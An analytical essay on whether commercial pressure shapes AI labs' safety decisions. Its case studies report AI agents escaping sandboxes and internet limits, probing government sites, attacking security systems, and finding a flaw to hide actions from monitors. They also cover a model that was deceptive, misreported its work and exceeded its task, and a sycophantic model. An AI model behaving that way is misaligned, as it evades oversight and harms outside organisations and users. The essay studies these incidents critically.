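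### Shorter tests before release

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski, Washington Post, 2024) reported that the company compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date, and planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. A year later, *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, Financial Times, 2025) reported that testers who once had six months to examine GPT-4 now had only days with new models. OpenAI said automated tests let it work faster.

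Both articles rely on anonymous sources who knew the work first-hand, but readers cannot check their accounts or tell whether they had quarrelled with the company. The sources blamed launch dates and competition rather than a demand from investors. If the shorter tests had missed a dangerous capability, outsiders could have suffered most of the harm. No catastrophe followed, but that is weak evidence that the tests were good enough, because even if hurrying had added a 1 per cent chance of disaster, it would have caused none 99 times out of 100.

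### An update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began to praise users' bad ideas and encourage their anger and doubts. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had warned that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, because its standard tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. The company later called the release the wrong decision. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, New York Times, 2025) reported that users were more likely to come back daily to this version, and that OpenAI gave this more weight than the testers' warning.

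This evidence is better than the reports of shortened testing, because OpenAI itself admits the central facts. A manager can see within days whether users are coming back, while harm to a lonely or unwell user may take months to appear, and the company may never learn of it. Investors in a growing company watch how many users return, but so would a manager who only wanted to make a popular product. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. The people harmed were mostly its own users, who could see the fault and complain about it.

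### Safety reports that came late

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a short report on the model's tests and safety, about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Google told TechCrunch that it had tested Gemini and considered the first release experimental, so a late report does not mean a company skipped the tests. But customers and outside researchers cannot judge those tests until the report appears, and by then people are already using the model.

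Writing a report costs little compared with training a model. The companies could easily have afforded to publish on time, so they probably gave the reports a low priority. But in September 2026, OpenAI published a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, with a link to the full report, on the day it began releasing the model.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that a safety framework should commit the company to pausing if it cannot put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic had made such a promise but rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

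Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. It promised instead to publish plans for its safety work and regular reports on risk. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues similarly implies that a leader whose rivals are close behind cannot be very cautious and stay ahead. The change also suited Anthropic commercially, because it was preparing to list its shares and investors might have disliked a promise that could halt its work. That does not show that investors asked for the change.

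The promise protected outsiders most when keeping it would have been expensive, such as during a close race with a rival. However, if Anthropic no longer expected to keep the promise, withdrawing it was more honest than letting people rely on it.

Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 AI safety policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, for Anthropic's earlier policy, was only 34 per cent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. In many of the policies, companies write only that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause. In several, they measure risk relative to competitors, so one company's lower standards could justify another's. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had weakened some promises without clear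 justification.

The scores rate written policies, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, nevertheless treats voluntary commitments as the rules that govern the most capable AI systems in practice. He considers them to have the weakest institutional design of the six arrangements he compares.

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, points out that within two weeks in June 2026, both companies warned that AI was advancing faster than regulation could keep up, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to list their shares. They could have believed their warnings and still released the models if each thought that stopping on its own would achieve nothing. The timing fits the view that the planned listings encouraged the releases, but both companies had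 also released new models regularly when no listing was near.

### A model for selected customers

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave access to selected companies and software maintainers so they could repair flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else to prevent harm that would have fallen mostly on third parties. No publicly known attack using the model had prompted the decision, so this is the best example of a company holding back before an accident.

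Anthropic also had selfish reasons to restrict its new model. Its reputation would have suffered if criminals had used the model in a wave of attacks. A shortage of computing capacity could have forced it to limit sales anyway. Calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises its power, and the selected companies included large customers that any developer would want. The restriction did not hold up Anthropic's business for long, since its June releases came two months later.

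### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on the latest models it intended to release. It had also put its largest planned training run on hold. That run restarted on 28 August, but some smaller experimental runs remained on hold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

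OpenAI wrote that its new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no total, but estimated that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing capacity as running the monitored models. If running those models cost $5 billion a year (an invented figure), monitoring them would cost about $1 billion a year. Because the monitoring is permanent, it could end up costing more than the two-week pause.

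OpenAI had its own reasons to stop. Agents that can break out of a test can damage its systems as well as other people's, and a second attack would have frightened customers and brought more lawsuits. The direct legal penalty was probably a minor reason. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size.

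OpenAI also had evidence that Astra, the model it was preparing, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, at which its framework requires stronger safeguards during development. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, although it had written the framework and could have changed it, as Anthropic had changed its own policy. This suggests that a voluntary threshold can influence a company's decisions, at least when the delay lasts only weeks.

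OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a small group of trusted testers got the most powerful cybersecurity functions, and most paying customers were to get the rest of the model within days. OpenAI warned that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, so part of the burden of its caution fell on some customers.

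When OpenAI tested attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company relies on separate filters to catch the rest. It also tested whether models facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of these tests, and Astra never did. These results all come from OpenAI, which sells the model. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, and that OpenAI depends partly on that reasoning to catch misconduct. OpenAI thus reduced the risk of cyber attacks but accepted a greater risk of missing misconduct.

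### The September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an agent in training got past OpenAI's limits on internet access. The company stopped the affected run and later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI also promised never to resume training the model from the stopped run. OpenAI therefore lost the money and time it had spent on that model.

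The same article gives a reason to doubt the safeguards OpenAI had described in August. Those rules require staff who receive a highest-priority alert to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In September, the system did not stop the run automatically, and staff were unsure whether they should. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If this was a highest-priority alert, they took about five times as long as the rules allowed.

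Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) quotes Sydney von Arx, who founded the AI safety organisation Nightingale. She asked whether OpenAI would apply a quick fix and resume as fast as possible, or find the underlying cause. The company resumed training on 1 October. It said the pause had lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. That count starts on the day of the incident, but OpenAI decided on the wider pause later and announced it on 25 September, so the wider pause may have lasted as little as six days.

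During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. The company repaired those flaws and barred internet access during frontier training, a restriction that may make some tasks harder to teach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in a pilot review earlier that year, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found another flaw, which would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

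Politicians gave OpenAI some reason to pause training, but the federal government did not force it to. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that lawmakers and experts were pressing AI companies to slow down, while President Trump said that the country was not going to be "putting on brakes". Hours before announcing the pause, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Another escape while it was explaining these incidents to federal agencies would have been very embarrassing. The pause is therefore consistent with both concern for outsiders and self-protection.

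### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always accurately disclose what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that it also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations.

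OpenAI had something to lose by shelving GPT-6.1. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model was less likely to give up when a task became hard. OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual conference for developers, who would have wanted to try the new model. Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, described the decision as a trade-off.

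But the fault would have hurt paying customers first, and Tsoy's model predicts that a supplier will invest in preventing harm to its customers. The decision is therefore good evidence that safety tests can stop a launch at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that the company would give up sales to protect people who aren't its customers.

The delay was also short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after shelving GPT-6.1 and between 17 and 47 days after the planned October release. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, and Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that OpenAI had added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before it shelved GPT-6.1. If GPT-6.1 would have brought in an extra $200 million a month (an invented figure), the delay cost about $300 million at most, and a scandal over a deceptive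 model could easily have cost more.

According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), the replacement beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 per cent on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. It was also the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a "High" rating for its ability to speed up the development of new AI, and it kept the "Critical" rating for cyberattacks. In response, OpenAI added monitoring and tightened its filters. The company had held back a model because it behaved badly, and seven weeks later it sold one with a higher risk rating in one category. These decisions are consistent, because a capable model that stays within its instructions may be safer than a weaker one that does not, though the shelving did not slow the growth in capability for long.

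### Whether slowing down was expensive

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September that the company could release advanced models more slowly without hurting its sales or growth. She told CNBC that even if development stopped at once, the world would already have a "massive" amount of intelligence to use, Hürriyet Daily News reports. Customers are still learning to use the models they have, so a company could keep selling existing models for some time. If she is right, the commercial pressure for speed is weaker than critics think, but OpenAI's pauses also cost it little, so they are poor evidence that it would make a large sacrifice.

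OpenAI's chief financial officer had a reason to play down the cost of a slowdown, because the company was in talks to raise money at a valuation of at least $1.2 trillion and investors had just heard the heads of the leading AI companies call for slower development. 财联社's *OpenAI首席财务官安抚市场* (2026) reports that she said the return on investment would guide OpenAI's next steps even if the technology had to slow down. She was also answering a question about a slowdown that might apply to every company, which would avoid the risk that a company may lose customers if it slows down alone.

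*OpenAI IPO Tensions* (Outlook Business, 2026) reports that she had been less relaxed in April 2026, when she doubted whether slowing revenue growth could support about $600 billion of planned spending on servers. That account relies on unnamed sources, and she later said publicly that demand was rising vertically and that OpenAI was ahead of plan. If the earlier report is accurate, a short delay might be harmless, but a long one would make it hard for OpenAI to pay for its computing capacity. A two-week pause cannot show how the company would behave if it faced a long delay.

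A shortage of computing capacity could explain part of the restraint. 黃 reports in *OpenAI財務長︰公司產品需求「垂直上升」 算力不足成主要瓶頸* that Friar said a lack of data-centre capacity had partly held the company back. If OpenAI already sells all the capacity it has, it loses few sales by postponing a model, and it might use some of the chips freed by a training pause to serve customers. But the same shortage gives it a strong reason to release a model that does more work per chip, as GPT-6.2 Astra does. The shortage therefore explains a pause in training better than it explains the decision to shelve an improved model. It also doesn't explain why both pauses came so soon after security failures.

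In December Friar said that investors' two main concerns were trust and the ability to make money, and that OpenAI would dare to hold back a model that was too powerful and not yet ready, according to 中财网's *OpenAI CFO直言：信任与变现成投资者最大关切* (2026). Investors who worry about trust may welcome a short delay that avoids a scandal. We can't tell from her remark whether they would accept a long delay that protected only strangers.

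### Pauses at Anthropic and a delay at Meta

Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. The company disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, that it had halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day and Fable 5.2 by November. The pause may have delayed these releases, but only briefly.

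Stopping an evaluation protects other organisations from the test itself, but it leaves the developer knowing less about what its model can do. Halting the evaluations was sensible if Anthropic could not yet run them safely, but it could have increased the risk to outsiders if Anthropic had then released a model without the results. The main source is Anthropic's own post, and the company had a listing ahead and a reputation for safety to defend.

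The evidence about Meta is weaker still. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg cited the delay of a Muse model in September, while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. A month earlier, the headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* had contrasted Meta with a more cautious OpenAI. Zuckerberg benefits from an example of Meta's restraint because he opposes a general slowdown. His claim may be true, but outsiders would need the original launch date and the test results to tell whether safety concerns caused the delay.

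### The cases compared

| Decision | Given up or put at risk | Who pressed | Who would bear the harm | What probably decided it | Quality of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shortens tests, 2024 and 2025 | Time to find dangers | Managers with launch dates and rivals | Users and strangers | Speed | Unnamed insiders; OpenAI denies cutting corners |
| OpenAI releases a flattering GPT-4o, 2025 | Users' wellbeing | Staff who favoured user figures | Mostly users | Good test results and daily return rates | Good; OpenAI admits the main facts |
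| Google and OpenAI release models without safety reports, 2025 | Outside scrutiny | Unknown | Users and strangers | Probably low priority | Good on dates, poor on motives |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | A protection for outsiders | Rivals, by its own account | Mostly strangers | Fear of falling behind | Good on the change; motives are its own account |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General sales | Unknown | Mostly strangers | Security, perhaps also capacity | Mainly the company |
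| OpenAI pauses training after the July 2026 attack | Two weeks of some training, longer for the largest run | Critics after the Hugging Face attack | Other organisations and OpenAI | The attack and Astra's risk rating | Detailed, but from the company |
| Anthropic halts tests and some training, summer 2026 | Several weeks of work | Unknown | Other organisations | Its models' break-ins | Mainly the company |
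| Meta delays a Muse model, 2026 | Sales for an unknown period | Unknown | Unclear | Unclear | Weak; its chief executive's claim |
| OpenAI pauses again, September 2026 | Up to 11 days and one model | Lawmakers and experts | Other organisations and OpenAI | An escape during training | Detailed, but from the company; outsiders had not verified its fixes |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | An October launch | Its safety staff | Customers first | Poor test results | Named official and press reports |

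Rivals, launch dates and user figures appear in these accounts more often than investors do. Investors could still matter indirectly, because a company that has promised them fast growth will set its launch dates and targets to match. But a founder who wanted to beat rivals would set similar ones. The cases are therefore stronger evidence that commercial goals sometimes outweigh warnings than that investors are the cause.

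### Accidents and publicity

Most of the restraint followed an incident. Both of OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's halted tests came after models had got past their limits, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra three days after announcing its second pause. An incident would make even a selfish company more careful, because it raises the company's estimates of how likely an accident is and how much one would hurt it. In this case, the attack on Hugging Face served as a warning but did little damage.

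The public also learns about only some of these decisions. Unhappy employees tell reporters about haste, and lawyers obtain documents after someone has been harmed, but a careless decision that harms nobody may stay secret. Companies can announce their own caution when it suits them. OpenAI published its account of the first pause on 18 August, after the two weeks had ended and it could also describe the improvements it had made.

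Cautious decisions are just as easy to miss, because nobody writes a news story when a team abandons a dangerous project in its first week. The Free Press Journal calls the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra a rare case of a major developer withholding a model on safety grounds. Such cases may be rare because most models pass their tests, because companies seldom announce failures, or because companies release models that should have failed. To find out which, researchers would need each developer's planned release dates, test results and postponements, including unannounced ones.

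## Share prices, shareholder votes, insurance terms and surveys

If investors and insurers expected an AI company to pay for the harm it causes, investors would pay less for its shares, and insurers would raise its premiums or refuse to cover it. The company would then have a financial reason to be careful before any accident happened.

### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's market value. Researchers first work out how the share normally moves with the market, often from about a year of daily prices, and then subtract that normal movement from what happened when the news came out. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the usual formula:

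abnormal return = R − α − β × M

R is the share's return that day and M is the market's. β measures how strongly the share usually follows the market, and α is the share's usual return on a day when the market is flat. Suppose β is 1.2, α is zero, the market falls by 2 per cent and the share falls by 5 per cent. The share would normally have fallen by 2.4 per cent, so the abnormal return is −2.6 per cent. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is a loss of $26 billion. Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over several days, in case the news leaked early or investors needed time to understand it, and average the totals across many events so that unrelated news cancels out.

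The method measures only the reaction to the part of the news that investors did not expect, and only the loss they think will fall on the company. Changes in rivals' share prices can also distort the result. In an example from Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), bad news about the chip maker Intel raises the share price of its competitor AMD. An industry index that includes AMD then rises too, which makes Intel's fall look larger. An accident at one AI developer might similarly help its rivals, or it might lower share prices across the industry and make the developer's own loss look smaller.

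### Reactions to incidents and laws

Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a much larger loss, averaging 21.04 per cent at five American financial companies, though the wider financial industry lost only 0.13 per cent over three days. With only five companies, one very large loss can account for most of the average. For example, losses of 85 per cent at one company and 5 per cent at each of the other four would average 21 per cent.

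Neither study isolates frontier developers, and there is very little evidence about them. OpenAI's shares are not listed, Anthropic's have traded only since 19 November 2026, and an AI accident at Alphabet or Meta would affect only one part of a much larger business. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after people noticed a factual error in an advertisement for its chatbot, Bard. The error hurt nobody, and investors were probably worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft, which had just announced its own chatbot. The episode shows that looking slow or clumsy can lower a company's market value, but it is weak evidence of how investors react when a company harms third parties.

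Most event studies of news from frontier developers measure how new capabilities affect other companies. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), for example, found that around Anthropic's announcements in early 2026, shares fell most at the companies whose revenue the new products threatened most directly. *The Social Risks* (2026) looked at the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Over the next two weeks, American companies in the bottom fifth for environmental, social and governance scores lost 2.9 per cent relative to their expected returns, while those in the top fifth gained about 1 per cent. Investors may have thought that less responsible companies would handle AI badly. But the result rests on a single date, and on that day the head of the Federal Reserve also signalled slower interest-rate rises, which could have affected the two groups differently.

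*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* examined company returns when the European Union proposed its AI Act in April 2021. Returns were higher for companies that combined a larger presence in the EU with faster hiring of AI staff. This suggests that investors did not see the law only as a cost, because the companies most exposed to it should then have done worse.

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 by type of AI risk, then tested whether shares that were more sensitive to each type of news earned higher returns. Only one category, misinformation, had a reliable effect. The shares most sensitive to this news earned 0.49 to 0.57 per cent a month more than the least sensitive, or 6 to 7 per cent a year, after adjusting for other known influences on returns. The peaks in this category came mostly from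 news about AI laws and policy. Investors therefore seem to want compensation for uncertainty about regulation. The articles did not provide a usable category for failures of AI systems themselves, so Shen could not test whether investors also want compensation for those.

### What buyers paid for Anthropic

Anthropic's listing is a more direct test, because the company told buyers in its prospectus that advanced AI could be catastrophic. A buyer who believed this should have demanded a discount. The value of a share is roughly next year's payout divided by the gap between the return investors require and the rate at which payouts grow. If that gap is 4 percentage points, $1 of payout is worth $25. A 1 per cent chance each year that the shares become worthless widens the gap to 5 points and cuts the price by a fifth, to $20. A 0.1 per cent annual chance would cut the price by only 2.4 per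 cent.

Buyers' estimates of Anthropic's value fell before the listing, but for other reported reasons. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October. They lowered this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, and to $1.2 trillion or $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. A 2.4 per cent discount for the risk of catastrophe would be too small to detect among changes this large.

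Demand was still strong. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its initial target of $78, and that about half of the institutions that wanted shares got none. The research company PitchBook had estimated a price of $79, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, then fell below $83 on 24 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* links the fall to a broader sell-off of technology shares, and reports that it added to worries about high valuations and the cost of data centres. The article lists risks to the future share price, including sales by insiders and cheaper rival models that anyone can download, but does not list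 harm to outsiders.

Even buyers who believed every warning might have paid this price. Because of limited liability, shareholders lose no more from an accident that costs $10 trillion than from one that costs $2 trillion and bankrupts the company. And if AI killed everyone, all other investments would be worthless too. Suppose an investor expects $100 to become $120 in Anthropic shares or $105 in government bonds, provided humanity survives. A 1 per cent chance of extinction reduces the averages to $118.80 and $103.95, so the shares are still the better choice. The risk gives him a reason to spend the money now instead of investing it, but not to prefer bonds. If many people spent more now, the prices of all assets would fall and interest rates would rise. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that long-term interest rates are therefore a better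 indicator of fear of extinction than share prices are, although rates would also rise if investors expected AI to make everyone rich.

The price of Anthropic's shares reflects the views of people who chose to buy them. These buyers had studied the company's accounts and had their own or their clients' money at stake, but they could not inspect its models. Investors who thought the company too dangerous could stay away, and the shares could sell without them because there were about six orders for every share available.

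### A delay that did not hurt the shares

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent to $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise added roughly $190 billion to the company's market value, whereas critics who think that investors punish caution would expect the shares to fall.

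Crediting the delay with this increase would be wrong. UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut* reports that the investment bank Baird published its first assessment of Anthropic on the same day, with a target price of $125. Before Amodei's announcement, the shares had also already risen by about 24 per cent from the low of $73.85 that CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports for 25 November. The few days of earlier trading were not enough to estimate a reliable β, the shares' sensitivity to the wider market. The news was not a complete surprise either. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei promised on the day of the listing to take "as long as is necessary" over training and release.

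Still, such a large rise would be hard to explain if shareholders had thought that a six-week pause would make Anthropic lose its place at the frontier. Amodei himself called the company's delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The episode is evidence against the claim that investors punish every safety delay, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would react to a year-long pause, or one that let a competitor take Anthropic's customers.

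### Shareholder votes

Shareholders can also ask for caution directly, by proposing resolutions at annual meetings. The results are usually advisory, so a company may ignore even a majority. These are four of the proposals on AI that shareholders of the largest technology companies voted on in 2024:

| Company | What the proposal requested | Votes in favour | Do founders have extra votes? |
|---|---|---|---|
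| Microsoft | A report on how it obtains and uses data for AI | About 36% | No |
| Alphabet | A report on the risks of AI misinformation | About 18% | Yes |
| Meta | A report on the risks of AI misinformation | About 17% | Yes |
| Amazon | A board committee to oversee AI | About 10% | No |

The vote totals at Alphabet and Meta understate support among other shareholders because the founders hold extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg held about 61 per cent of Meta's votes. If he followed the board's advice and voted against the proposal, the 17 per cent in favour came entirely from the other 39 per cent, which means more than 40 per cent of the votes cast by everyone else supported it. The same calculation for Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin held about 51 per cent of the votes, gives more than a third.

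Support was lowest at Amazon, where each share has one vote, so founders' control does not explain the result there. Support also depends on what a proposal asks for, since many investors will ask for a report but will not tell directors how to organise the board. None of the four proposals asked a company to delay a model or spend more on preventing a catastrophe, so the votes cannot show whether shareholders would accept lower profits for either purpose.

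In theory, a diversified investor should be the most willing to support such proposals, because it also owns the businesses that an accident would harm. But Vanguard, one of the largest managers of index funds, said it had backed none of about 400 environmental and social proposals at American companies in the year to June 2024. Vanguard may have thought the proposals were badly written or unnecessary, but its record fits the view that a fund manager gains too little from confronting a company to make the effort worthwhile.

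### What insurers will cover

An insurer has a stronger reason than most shareholders to think about rare losses, since it has to pay for them. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI from some policies. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, also prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Such exclusions affect businesses that use AI as well as its developers.

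An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could handle a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not one mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 million in a year. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims and pay about $100 million. If all the clients depend on the same AI model and it fails for all of them at once, the average annual cost is still $100 million, but the insurer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of owing $100 billion, which few insurers could pay, whatever premium they had charged.

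AI developers appear to have little insurance for their size. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new kinds of AI risk, though another person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Trout estimates that commercial insurers cover one company for at most roughly $20 billion, and $300 million is 1.5 per cent of that. According to CBS News, Anthropic says in its prospectus that it may not be able to insure itself adequately, because insurers have no experience of writing such policies.

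These small amounts of insurance could reflect either insurers refusing to sell more or developers declining to buy it. Shavell's theory predicts that a company would not pay to insure losses it could leave to its victims. An insurer may also exclude a risk because it lacks the data to price it, rather than because it has found the risk to be high. Some insurers also have a financial interest in the argument, because they sell separate AI policies to customers whose ordinary cover has shrunk.

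An insurance exclusion gives a developer no reward for becoming safer, because there is no premium that falls when the developer improves its security. By contrast, the bonds that Texas required of oil drillers worked because careless operators had to pay more. A law that made cover compulsory would still need insurers able to provide it.

### Executives who would sacrifice value

John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), and many said they would harm their own companies to satisfy investors. Eighty per cent would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Fifty-five per cent would delay a new project for the same purpose, even if this sacrificed a little of the company's value. And 78 per cent would give up some value to make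 earnings look smoother from year to year.

The executives' answers support the claim that companies give in to investor pressure, since executives have no obvious reason to invent such behaviour. Safety testing is similar to the spending they said they would cut, because it costs money this quarter and may never have a visible benefit. Caskey and Ozel's study of workplace injuries also supports the claim, and it measured what companies did rather than relying on what executives said.

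The survey is more than 20 years old, however, and asked about ordinary businesses. Executives said what they would do in a hypothetical situation, and those who agreed to answer may differ from those who did not. Earnings targets also matter less to a company that investors value for its growth. For OpenAI and Anthropic, comparable pressure would come from a revenue forecast or a promised launch date, and nobody has asked their managers the same questions.

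### The Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 people who study AI risks professionally, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 participants completed all of them. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as usual, and once assuming that both make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

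The experts put the average chance of a catastrophe within five years from AI's dangerous capabilities at 21.5 per cent without a change and 12 per cent with affordable precautions. For catastrophe from competition between developers or states, the chance fell from 16.6 to 7 per cent. The experts therefore thought that affordable precautions could prevent a large part of the danger, but that companies and governments would not take them without a change. In their comments, they blamed races and the advantage of being first. They rated developers as only moderately to highly vulnerable to most risks, because developers face lawsuits and lost reputation while the public suffers the direct harm. They rated the companies that supply data and computing capacity as the least vulnerable.

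A large developer could pay the damages from some of these catastrophes. Anthropic, for example, had about twice the study's $100 billion threshold in cash after its listing. The probabilities also cover AI as a whole, so they can't be compared with one company's share price. Another developer might cause the accident, and Anthropic might survive it.

The participants know the technical field but are not trained forecasters, and Saeri and colleagues note that domain experts often give higher probabilities to extreme events than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Selection could push the figures up further. The researchers invited 826 people by email or through colleagues, and 163 took part. Many of the other participants nominated themselves or came through professional networks. Participants rated only the risks in their own field, which are the ones most likely to worry them.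 Some may work for organisations with an interest in how governments regulate AI. An Australian bank paid for the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say it did not influence the results.

The experts considered developers and governments most responsible, but this is partly a moral judgment, because the question combined who causes a risk, who can reduce it and who should. The experts could agree that developers should act without agreeing on why developers don't. The study's questions did not cover investors.

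### Letters from staff

Employees can see test results and deadlines that investors, insurers and outside experts cannot. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that special corporate structures are not enough to change this. They asked companies to stop punishing staff who criticise them and to let employees report risks to the public if internal channels fail.

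Six of the letter's 13 signers were anonymous. A month earlier, reporters had revealed that OpenAI could cancel the shares of departing employees who refused to promise never to criticise it, a rule the company then dropped. People who speak out despite such a threat are more believable than people who gain from what they say, although a former employee may also have a grievance. The letter described incentives in general terms and gave no example of investors causing a company to skip a test.

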